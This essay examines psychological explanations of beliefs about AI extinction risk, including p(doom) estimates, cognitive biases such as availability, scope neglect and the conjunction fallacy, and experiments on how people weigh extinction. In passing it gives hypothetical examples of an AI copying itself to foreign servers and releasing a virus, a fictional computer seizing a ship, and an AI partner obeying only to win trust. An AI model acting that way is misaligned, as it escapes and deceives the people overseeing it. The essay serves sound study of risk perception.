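# Psychological explanations of beliefs about AI risk: why people overlook it, why people fear it, and what such explanations prove

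## What it means to explain a belief about AI risk psychologically

To explain a belief psychologically is to attribute it to a mental cause, such as a fear, a wish or a habit of thought, rather than to the evidence for it. Such explanations are common in the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). People who think AI could destroy humanity are often told that they are frightened, are religious or have something to sell, while people who think the danger is small are told that they are in denial or that their salaries depend on not seeing it.

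Explaining why a person believes a claim does not settle whether the claim is true. A homeowner who cannot afford a new roof might glance at the old one from the garden and decide it is sound. The wish to save money may explain this belief very well, but someone still has to inspect the roof to learn its condition, and it may turn out to be fine. The wish does affect how far a neighbour should trust the homeowner. If he would call the roof sound even if it were full of holes, his opinion is no evidence that it is sound or that it leaks.

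With AI nobody can go up the ladder yet, since much of the dispute is about what future systems will do.

### What people disagree about

AI extinction risk is the possibility that AI systems kill all humans or permanently take control from them. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, disinformation, fraud and job loss. Many other worries fall between these two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks. They judged that if developers and governments carry on as usual, 18 of these risks each have a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

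The sharpest disagreements are about extinction, and people often state their position as a single number called p(doom), the probability they put on AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing it. Estimates cover almost the whole range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists two pioneers of neural networks, Yann LeCun at 0% and Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, and puts Yudkowsky at almost 100%. In Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.9% over the next century unless humanity changes course, while Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, gives 15% over several decades.

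Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation, and the time frame varies from a few years to no limit. But answers still vary widely when everyone is asked the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) revisits a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Answers also varied when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics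 professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80%, others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and others said that nobody knows enough to say.

Even the same group of forecasters can give very different estimates depending on how fast they assume AI will progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in mid-2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%.

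P(doom) estimates are hard to check for accuracy. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a date, then waiting for the result. This works poorly for a forecast that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. Harford also quotes Hinton, who recently called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Without a record of hits and misses, people look for other reasons to trust or dismiss an estimate, and the supposed state of mind of the person who gave it is always available as one.

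### The mechanisms and the fallacy

Salience is how strongly something draws attention, regardless of its importance. A dripping tap at night is more salient than carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler, which has no smell and makes no noise but is far more dangerous.

The availability heuristic is judging how likely or common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, gave the example of a person who estimates the local divorce rate by thinking of divorces among acquaintances. In one of their experiments, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that first place was twice as common. Words that begin with K are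 easier to think of than words with K in third place. Estimates of causes of death may be biased in the same way. An essay on the website Read the Sequences, also called *Availability*, describes a 1978 study whose subjects thought homicide caused more deaths than suicide, when suicide caused twice as many. They probably made this mistake because people talk more about murders.

Tversky and Kahneman say, though, that ease of recall is generally a valid clue to how often something happens, because frequent events are easier to remember than rare ones. Availability misleads when something besides frequency makes examples easy to recall.

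A person using the affect heuristic judges both the risks and the benefits of a thing by an overall good or bad feeling about it, without needing any examples. Someone who loves motorcycles may rate them as both more useful and safer than a neighbour who hates the noise does, although a machine can be both useful and deadly.

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. The standard account is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). In her example, people want to believe that they will do well academically. This wish affects how they search their memory, so they may recall more of their past successes than their failures and work out theories about why their kind of personality does well, without noticing that they also know things that point the other way. But Kunda argues that people cannot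 believe whatever they like. They try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they cannot, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion.

Kunda also reports an objection that critics had raised since the 1970s, that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without a motive. Students may expect good marks because they want them, or because they have had good marks before and naturally infer that they will again. Kunda replied by looking for the mechanism, the biased search itself, as well as the flattering conclusion.

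The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring that a belief is false merely from where it came from. Suppose a girl believes the stove is hot because her older brother, who wants the kitchen to himself, told her so. His motive is a reason for her to check the stove, but it isn't evidence that the stove is cold.

### Two explanations from 1950

Two of the oldest psychological explanations in this debate appeared in 1950, and they account for opposite views. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) discusses what Alan Turing called the "Heads in the Sand" objection to the idea that machines could think. It holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. Turing admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but thought it affected most who considered the matter. He wrote that people like to believe Man is superior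 to the rest of creation, and would most like to believe he is necessarily superior, because then he is in no danger of "losing his commanding position". Turing expected this feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, because they value the power of thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the objection too insubstantial to need refuting, and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate.

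Turing was writing about machine thought, not extinction, but losing a commanding position is close to what people now fear as loss of control. The passage is a psychological observation with no study behind it. Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, said that Turing had intended the paper less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as propaganda. Still, Turing answered the objections from mathematics, consciousness and the nervous system one by one on their merits, rather than using his diagnosis in place of an argument.

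Turing also offered a quite different explanation of the same disbelief. A man has seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each good for one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines must be like that. Turing compared him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English. His disbelief comes from too small a sample, not from dread. A person who denied in 1950 that machines could think might have been moved by either cause or both, and the denial itself would not show which. Kunda's critics raised the same difficulty a generation later.

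The American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov made the opposite diagnosis. In the 1930s he was bored with plots in which robots destroy their creators, so he wrote a different kind of robot story. From 1942 his robots obeyed the Three Laws of Robotics, built-in rules meant above all to stop them from harming people. In *I, Robot*, a 1950 collection of his robot stories, he coined the term "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's novel. LitCharts, in *Irrationality, Fear, and Folly*, defines it as a fear of mechanical men based on the belief that they will replace or dominate humans, a fear the stories present as irrational.

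Asimov called the fear of robots irrational because he argued that robots are artefacts, and people design artefacts to be safe, as when they put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs. His diagnosis therefore depends on whether designers can build something like the Three Laws into robots. If they can, a strong fear of robots is a reflex worth explaining away, but if they can't, the people who have it have noticed a real danger. Asimov could stipulate in his fiction that robots follow such laws, yet things still go wrong in his plots. In one, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells a computer called The Brain not to get upset about possible deaths, and it takes full control of a ship with men aboard. A diagnosis of "denial" also depends on the facts, since a person can be in denial only about something real.

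### Three questions to put to each case

When someone attributes a belief about AI to fear, pride or watching too many films, we can ask three questions. Does the proposed psychological mechanism exist? Does it affect the people in question? Would they hold the belief whether or not it were true?

Experiments unrelated to AI can often show that a psychological mechanism is real. The work on the letter K does this for availability, and Kunda's review does it for motivated reasoning, within the limits she sets. Asimov noticed a pattern in stories, which is much weaker evidence for a claim about readers.

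A mechanism may be real and still play no part in a given dispute. If the Frankenstein complex were mainly a reflex of people who know little about machines, the public should be more alarmed than specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute found the reverse on one question. Members of the public gave a 35% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. Such an event is far less extreme than a robot uprising, so the result does not refute Asimov's idea, but the idea should be tested against this kind of evidence and seldom is. Correlations can also mislead. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. They may be less worried because they have not encountered the arguments,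 or they may have found the arguments weak at first sight and not read further.

Looking at the reasons people give doesn't settle the matter either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about two thirds of the basic disagreements concerned causes and forecasts, such as whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Only 11% concerned values. These results make the dispute look like an ordinary one about how the world works, but Koçak and colleagues note that they studied expressed reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. Kunda's theory also predicts that motivated people will produce respectable arguments.

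Sergiu Klainerman's essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) shows how easily either side of the debate can be given a psychological diagnosis. Klainerman, a mathematician, writes that people in AI treat superintelligence as a Holy Grail and also as a "cool doomsday scenario to scare all of us with". A reader of Turing could reply that a mathematician who defends human creativity against machines is just the kind of intellectual Turing had in mind. Neither remark addresses Klainerman's argument that improving parts of an AI system under human direction is very different from a system that keeps improving itself, much as chemists can make many components of a cell but cannot yet make a living one. To judge that comparison, one has to think about AI systems and cells. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan warns that even expert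 scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning, and that motivated reasoning may itself lead us to see it only in those who disagree with us.

It is hardest to establish whether people would hold the belief even if it were false, a question philosophers treat formally in debunking arguments. The answer is often "partly", because availability usually reflects real frequencies and, on Kunda's account, people can believe what they wish only as far as they can find reasons for it. Asimov later wrote that a machine becomes frightening in proportion to the loss of human control over it. A fear that varied in this way would provide some information about the machine, but one that stayed the same however the machine was built would provide none, and the machine might still be dangerous.

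## Biases said to make people overlook extinction: Yudkowsky's 2008 list

In his 2008 book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky described about a dozen biases, which are errors that push most people's judgement the same way. He argued that each could distort how people think about threats to the whole species, including AI, engineered viruses, nanotechnological weapons and asteroids. People sometimes asked him why, if the danger is real, more people aren't doing something about it, and he offered the biases as possible answers.

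Yudkowsky wrote that there was "not yet experimental literature specific to the psychology of existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival. Each item on his list therefore combines an experiment about something else, such as birds or bank tellers, with his argument that people make the same mistake about extinction. Some of the biases would make people misjudge how likely extinction is, while others would make them care less or do less about it without changing their estimate.

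### Nobody remembers an extinction

Yudkowsky's list starts with the availability heuristic. The 1978 study that found people overrating homicide also found that they thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors correlated with the coverage of deaths in two newspapers, at 0.85 and 0.89.

Yudkowsky's main example is flood insurance, which people refuse to buy even when subsidies bring the price far below what the cover is worth. The geographer Robert Kates concluded in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". They worried only about losses up to the size of those from recent floods. Dams can make this worse by stopping the small floods, so that people feel safe and take fewer precautions. The rare big flood then does so much damage that the average yearly loss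 goes up.

Nobody has lived through a human extinction, so on this account experience leads people to greatly underestimate how bad a disaster could be. The closest event may be the Toba supereruption around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand people alive, long before writing existed.

This argument is good, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. Nobody could remember a human extinction whether such events were likely or not, so a feeling of safety that rests on having no memory of one is no evidence about the risk either way. Insurers can work out a fair price for flood cover from past floods, which is how researchers know that people who refuse a cheap policy are making a mistake. Nobody can work out the risk of extinction from AI this way, so the flood studies can't show whether someone who puts it at 1% is too low, too high or about right.

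Availability can also make people too worried. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang reexamine the biases in relation to AI. They point out that someone who has just watched a film in which killer robots destroy the world may find AI more dangerous. People also tend to believe what they hear repeatedly, whether predictions of doom or a company's assurances that its product is safe.

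Hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable, has a less direct link to extinction. In a 1995 experiment based on a real legal case, people judged a city's decision not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge that could cause a flood if it became blocked. Of those told only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to require precautions. Of those also told that the flood had happened, 57% thought it had been likely enough that the city was negligent. Warning people about hindsight bias made no real difference.

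Yudkowsky argues that people who find past disasters obvious will expect to see the next one coming, and will underestimate what it would take to prevent it. NASA had warning signs about the space shuttle Challenger's O-ring seals before it exploded in 1986, but to prevent the disaster, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious. This example gives some support to people who doubt warnings about AI, since it implies that many serious-looking warnings are not followed by disaster.

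### The price of a bird

The standard example of scope neglect comes from a survey about migrating birds. Researchers told three groups that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds die each year in oil ponds, and asked how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the third group offered only 10% more than the first for a hundred times as many birds.

The most widely accepted explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and answer according to how that picture makes them feel. Other researchers suggest that people pay for the warm glow of having helped, or have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment". Yudkowsky reports similar results for human lives. When researchers multiplied the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water by 600, the amount people would pay to remove it rose only about fourfold,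 from $3.78 to $15.23. He argues that we likewise don't become ten times more determined to stop a threat when it grows from 10 million deaths to 100 million.

The bird survey is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, defends surveys of this kind, which economists use to put a price on things that nobody sells. He notes that Exxon sponsored the bird survey and that people filled in the questionnaire by themselves in Atlanta shopping malls. They also read that the birds at stake made up much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of the population. Someone who cared about the population more than about each bird had some reason to treat the three cases alike. A few very large answers also made the averages less reliable. When Carson left the extremes out of the averages, people did say they would pay more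 to save a larger share of the birds, though the amounts still didn't rise steadily. He concedes that the survey probably counts as evidence of scope neglect.

Carson's stronger point is that more than 30 other studies found that people offered more money for more of a good. He also disputes another of Yudkowsky's examples, that people in Toronto would pay only a little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. Carson checked the original graph and found a difference of about 50%.

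So people don't ignore numbers altogether. But Carson says his tests are not about how large the difference should be. Paying 50% more for a whole province of lakes is still a weak response to scale, which is enough for Yudkowsky's argument.

However, scope neglect could explain only part of how people respond to AI risk, because it concerns how much they care about a loss. A person may feel no worse about eight billion deaths than about a million and still estimate the chance of each accurately. Scope neglect might therefore explain why someone with a p(doom) of 10% carries on as usual, but it can't explain why someone else's p(doom) is 0.1%.

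### When useful things seem safe

The affect heuristic does concern judgments of probability. People tend to think that the riskier a technology is, the smaller its benefits are. We might instead expect risk and benefit to rise together or to be unrelated, since useful technologies may be dangerous or safe, but few people would tolerate one that was both dangerous and useless. Finucane (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, tested why people link the two this way by giving them information about only one. People who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits then judged its risks lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks, and people who read that the risks were high judged the benefits smaller. In a separate study, people who had to answer quickly linked the two even more closely.

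Yudkowsky thinks this is especially likely with future technologies, because people know so little about them. He gives himself as an example. He once expected AI to bring the largest benefits of any technology, and it caused him "not the least anxiety". After years of work on the subject, he still expected the benefits but had come to think more powerful technologies also carried more difficult risks.

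Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the information study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They found the same pattern, except that people did not think a technology riskier after reading that it had few benefits. The result that matters most for Yudkowsky's argument, that news of benefits makes a technology seem safer, was replicated. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings are the cause. People might instead reason that a very useful technology must have passed more safety checks.

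If the effect carries over to AI, people who hear that AI will cure diseases should come to think it less likely to kill everyone. People who read about its dangers should likewise come to underrate its benefits, and those who already dislike AI because of what it does to illustrators may overrate the chance of extinction. The heuristic would then explain some complacency among enthusiasts and some alarm among critics.

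### Detailed stories of doom and of safety

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. In the classic experiment, 88 students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. They then ranked statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

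Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and gave significantly higher figures.

This bias can push people towards alarm. In a story, a particular company might build a superintelligent system in 2029, which copies itself to servers abroad and then releases an engineered virus. The story is less likely than the general claim that AI somehow causes extinction, because it is only one way that could happen. Yet it may feel more likely, and a reader who learned to fear AI from it may overestimate the danger.

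Yudkowsky warns that detailed reassurances mislead in the same way. If humanity is safe only as long as five safeguards all work, describing each one makes the plan sound more reliable, even though each is one more thing that can fail.

People also overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. In an experiment that Davies and Roy-Stang describe, people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. They preferred the first bet, which wins 48% of the time, to the second, which wins 52% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people will likewise underestimate the chance of extinction, because it could happen in any of many ways.

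This step depends on a claim about AI that no experiment with marbles can test. A sceptic might say that AI extinction is like the first bet because it requires several things to happen: developers must build extremely capable systems, those systems must have harmful goals, people must fail to notice or stop them, and the systems must have the means to kill everyone. If five such steps have an 80% chance each, the chance of all five is only 33%, and someone who found each step plausible would probably guess higher. Someone more worried might say that there are many developers and many ways to lose control. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one occurs, and most people would probably guess lower. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same bias can make p(doom) too high or too low, depending on whether the danger is described as a series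 of required steps or a set of alternative routes.

The Linda effect is real but smaller than first reported. According to Davies and Roy-Stang, 58% of people made the error when economists repeated the experiment in 2010, but only 33% did when they could earn a little money for a correct answer. When people could discuss the question with two others, the figure fell to 17%. Yudkowsky had stressed that money does not remove biases. Payment didn't eliminate the error here, but it reduced it considerably. Researchers who have argued about AI risk with colleagues for years are also better placed to avoid such errors than a student who answers alone.

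### Too sure of the answer

Yudkowsky also lists overconfidence, which applies to everyone who gives an extreme p(doom). In one study, people answered general-knowledge questions with ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true figure. About 20 of the 1,000 true figures should have fallen outside these ranges, but 426 did. Experts can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed, giving ranges meant to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height. None of the seven ranges contained it.

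Yudkowsky concludes that when experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a million, without good statistics or a precise, well-tested model, we should expect them to be wrong about one time in 20. This counts equally against LeCun's p(doom) of 0% and Yudkowsky's own of almost 100%. Yudkowsky had once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018. By 2008 he had recognized the same error in this forecast and called it "complete gibberish".

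Anchoring has no fixed direction either. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 15 or 65 and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was above or below that number. When people then estimated the percentage, the median answer was 25 in the group that saw 15 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that a respected researcher's forecast could influence other experts in the same way, with a frightening forecast raising their estimates of the risk and a reassuring one lowering them. Yudkowsky suspects that films can act as anchors too.

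The last bias in this group is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already thinks. The psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and let them test other triplets until they felt sure they knew the rule. Only 21% found it, which was any three numbers in ascending order. Most people had tried only triplets that fitted their own guess, such as 8-10-12. Yudkowsky thinks people may look harder for reasons humanity will survive than for reasons it won't, because extinction is so unpleasant to contemplate. Davies and Roy-Stang give an opposite example, in which people take a few failures as proof that AI is uncontrollable, though such failures are very rare or developers have since corrected them.

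### The room filling with smoke

Yudkowsky took his last bias from social psychology. In experiments reported by Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1969, smoke came in under the door of a room where people were sitting. Of those who were alone, 75% left to report it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. When one person sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, that person reported it only 10% of the time, even as the room became hazy.

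The drop in reporting for groups of three is larger than it first appears, because if each person had behaved as people do alone, at least one of the three would have reported the smoke about 98% of the time.

Psychologists usually give two explanations. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less need to act because someone else could. The other is pluralistic ignorance, in which people who are unsure whether something is an emergency look to the others for clues. Because everyone is trying to look calm, they all conclude that nothing is wrong. Selfishness can't explain the result, since the smoke threatened the people in the room themselves.

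Yudkowsky suggests that people who ask why nobody is doing anything about extinction are also waiting for others to act, and that their own hesitation may be part of the answer. Other people's calm therefore shouldn't be treated as proof that AI is safe, because when everyone takes their cue from everyone else, a thousand calm people may know no more than one. But the experiment doesn't show that AI is dangerous either. The experimenters knew there was smoke in the room because they had put it there, whereas people may also stay calm because there is no danger.

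Pluralistic ignorance is also strongest when people keep their worries to themselves, and many AI researchers now state theirs publicly, with numerical estimates. In a group where most people are alarmed, looking to others for cues increases worry. Davies and Roy-Stang note that someone whose friends all think AI threatens humanity's survival may adopt that view uncritically, just as someone with relaxed friends may play down the risks.

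### Two later lists for AI

In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a shorter list for a paper on AI and human survival. By then many experiments on biases had failed when other psychologists repeated them, so he picked some biases that had held up well and were obviously relevant to AI. A prospective coauthor had the passage removed, fearing that AI researchers would know too little cognitive science, and Critch published it only after 2023. He kept scope neglect, which was on Yudkowsky's list, and wrote that it could make people overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it. He didn't say that the biases he dropped from Yudkowsky's list had failed to hold up. One of the papers he cited in support of scope neglect was by Carson, who argues against it.

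Critch's other choices mostly concern the people who build AI. The illusion of control is the belief that one has more control over events than one does. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing project, which researchers have observed in software teams. The mere-exposure effect, which was robust in a review of 208 experiments, makes people like things more as they encounter them more often, so developers who have worked with a system for months may come to feel that it is safe. Optimism bias leads people to think they are less likely than others to get cancer or divorced. Critch's point is that developers may likewise think their own system safer than other people's. The bias applies less obviously to the risk of extinction itself, which is the same for everyone. Critch's claim is narrower than Yudkowsky's and easier to test, because developers' expectations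 can be compared with how their systems behave.

Davies and Roy-Stang cover about twenty biases, with possible remedies for most of them. They review existing research, and they repeat the bird figures without Carson's objections. Their own contribution is mostly suggestions about where known biases might appear in work on AI. For example, policymakers may think only of the chatbot they know and forget very different systems. The illusion of control seems to grow under stress and competition, so it may be worst in companies racing to release a product. People overestimate their self-control, so they may trust themselves to check an AI system's answers and then not do it.

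These suggestions are plausible, but researchers have named more than 200 biases, so it is easy to find one that fits almost any opinion about AI. Yudkowsky warned readers against using his list on their opponents. The better test is to predict an error and then look for it, and Davies and Roy-Stang propose several such studies. One would ask whether people give a higher probability to Meta creating human-level AI this century than to anyone creating it. Another would test the bystander effect by surveying whether people who fear a catastrophe are least likely to act when they believe that others are doing nothing. A third would have people play a game with AI partners that follow their instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, and then rate how much control they had. Davies and Roy-Stang see a weakness in this last design, since a partner that obeys every instruction might be doing so only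 to win the player's trust.

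## Experiments on how people judge and plan for human extinction

In 2008 Yudkowsky had to argue from experiments on other subjects, such as birds and bank tellers, because nobody had run experiments on extinction itself. Psychologists have since run several. In some, people judged how bad extinction would be compared with a disaster that leaves survivors. In others, they decided how to spend a budget on preventing several kinds of extinction at once. Most of the experiments left the cause of extinction open, so AI was only one possible cause among others.

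### Which step is worse?

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would rank these in that order, from best to worst, but Parfit asked whether the difference between the first two or the last two is greater. He thought the difference between the last two is greater, because humanity loses its whole future only if everyone dies, and he predicted that most people would disagree.

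In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe", didn't say what killed people, and lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% deaths worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no deaths and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

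With eight billion people alive, a catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore judge the first loss to be worse than the second. A person who finds extinction uniquely bad has to give a lot of weight to something else, such as the people who would have lived later.

As Parfit had expected, only a minority (23%) of the British participants who answered this question found extinction uniquely bad. Americans and Oxford students gave similar answers. But in a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad, and respondents on average thought that reducing the risk deserved funding somewhat more than education or health care did.

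Schubert and colleagues gave other participants different versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it left people unable to have children but killed nobody. In a third, participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but would have no future if it lost everyone. In the last, they read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad in each version.

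| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims and so concentrate on the immediate deaths. More people notice that a whole species would end when the victims are zebras, or when humans are sterilized and nobody dies. The evidence from sterilization is weaker, because the increase among Americans was small enough to be due to chance. A permanent loss of control over AI might kill few people at first, so someone who judges disasters by their immediate deaths could think it fairly mild.

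They also conclude that people neglect the long term unless someone mentions it. The reminder made a large difference, but perhaps not only because it drew attention to the long term. The original question didn't say that the survivors could recover. A participant who assumed that civilisation would never recover from losing four fifths of its people had little reason to think that losing everyone was much worse, and the reminder corrected that assumption. It also put "the long-term consequences" in bold type, while no version asked people to remember the suffering of the dying, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In a shorter article about the same experiments, also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) says that the public's views on this question may be relatively unstable, partly because most people haven't thought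 much about it.

The people in the last column had thought a lot about extinction. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through social media groups on extinction risk and a newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The researchers suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may lead people to work on preventing it. The reverse is also possible, since members of the movement are likely to come across Parfit's argument after they join. Only 28 people in this group answered the original version.

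### Why chances of survival multiply

Someone who wants to prevent extinction still has to decide which danger to work on. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks, one with a 10% chance of killing everyone and one with a 1% chance. It has to survive both. It survives the larger risk in 90% of cases, and in 99% of those it also survives the smaller one, so its overall chance is 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1%. With any number of independent risks, the chance of survival is

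(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

where each p is the probability that one of the risks destroys humanity.

Halving the larger risk raises the chance of survival from about 89.1% to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94.1%. Removing the smaller risk raises it only to 90%, which is about a fifth of the gain.

In this example, people could reach the right decision without multiplying, because taking five percentage points off one risk is obviously better than taking one point off another. When the risks are very large, though, the bigger reduction in points can be the worse choice. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, imagine that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases that overall chance to 3.6%, while raising the 40%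 to 80% increases it to only 3.2%. The five-point improvement helps more than the forty-point one because protection against one catastrophe is useless if the other kills everyone.

Elga and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a fixed budget among risks when each dollar spent on a given risk raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount. For each risk, they divide the current chance of survival by the increase the whole budget would buy. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending on a risk raises its ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, the remaining money should keep the two equal.

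For example, suppose humanity has a 30% chance of surviving one risk, and spending the whole budget on it would add 60 percentage points. Humanity has a 40% chance of surviving another risk, and spending the whole budget on that one would add 50 points. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.8. Spending 65% of the money on the first risk and 35% on the second brings both ratios to 1.15 and raises humanity's overall chance of survival from 12% to 39.7%. An even split would give 39%, and spending everything on the first risk would give 36%. Sometimes it is best to spend everything on one risk. If a budget could either halve the 10% risk or almost remove the 1% risk, the ratios would be 18 and about 99, and all the money should go to the 10% risk.

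### How people divided the money

Elga and colleagues asked Americans to imagine running an organization that works to prevent extinction, with $100 million to divide among three possible disasters. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. In the first experiment, 783 people each solved six such problems.

Participants sensibly gave more to the risks that money could reduce most. But they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive, and on average they divided the money more evenly than they should have. Some of this evenness may come from the averaging. If half the participants gave all their money to preventing one disaster and half gave all of it to preventing another, the average would be an even split, though no participant divided the money evenly.

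Elga and colleagues then tried two other ways of presenting the same problems to new participants. One gave the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. The other also showed how many times greater that chance would become if the disaster received the whole budget. Neither helped, as the correlation between people's allocations and the best ones was 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.52 in both new ones. The extra figure seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a question checking whether they were following, compared with about a third in the other versions. Elga and colleagues suggest offering decision-makers a choice of complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, so that they don't have to do the multiplication themselves.

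The experiment used risks far larger than most people believe humanity faces. One problem gave three disasters probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving all three. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elga agreed with a reader that multiplying the chances of survival makes only a modest difference when every risk is below 10%. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, reducing the larger risk by one percentage point is worth only 10% more than reducing the smaller one by the same amount.

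The mistake would therefore matter little for someone whose p(doom) is 5%, but a lot for someone whose p(doom) is 95%. Suppose the second person thinks humanity has a 95% chance of surviving everything except AI. Reducing the AI risk by one percentage point would then raise humanity's overall chance of survival by 0.95 points, while reducing the other risks by one point would raise it by only 0.05. By this person's figures, money spent on asteroids or pandemics is nearly wasted unless reducing those risks is far cheaper than reducing AI risk.

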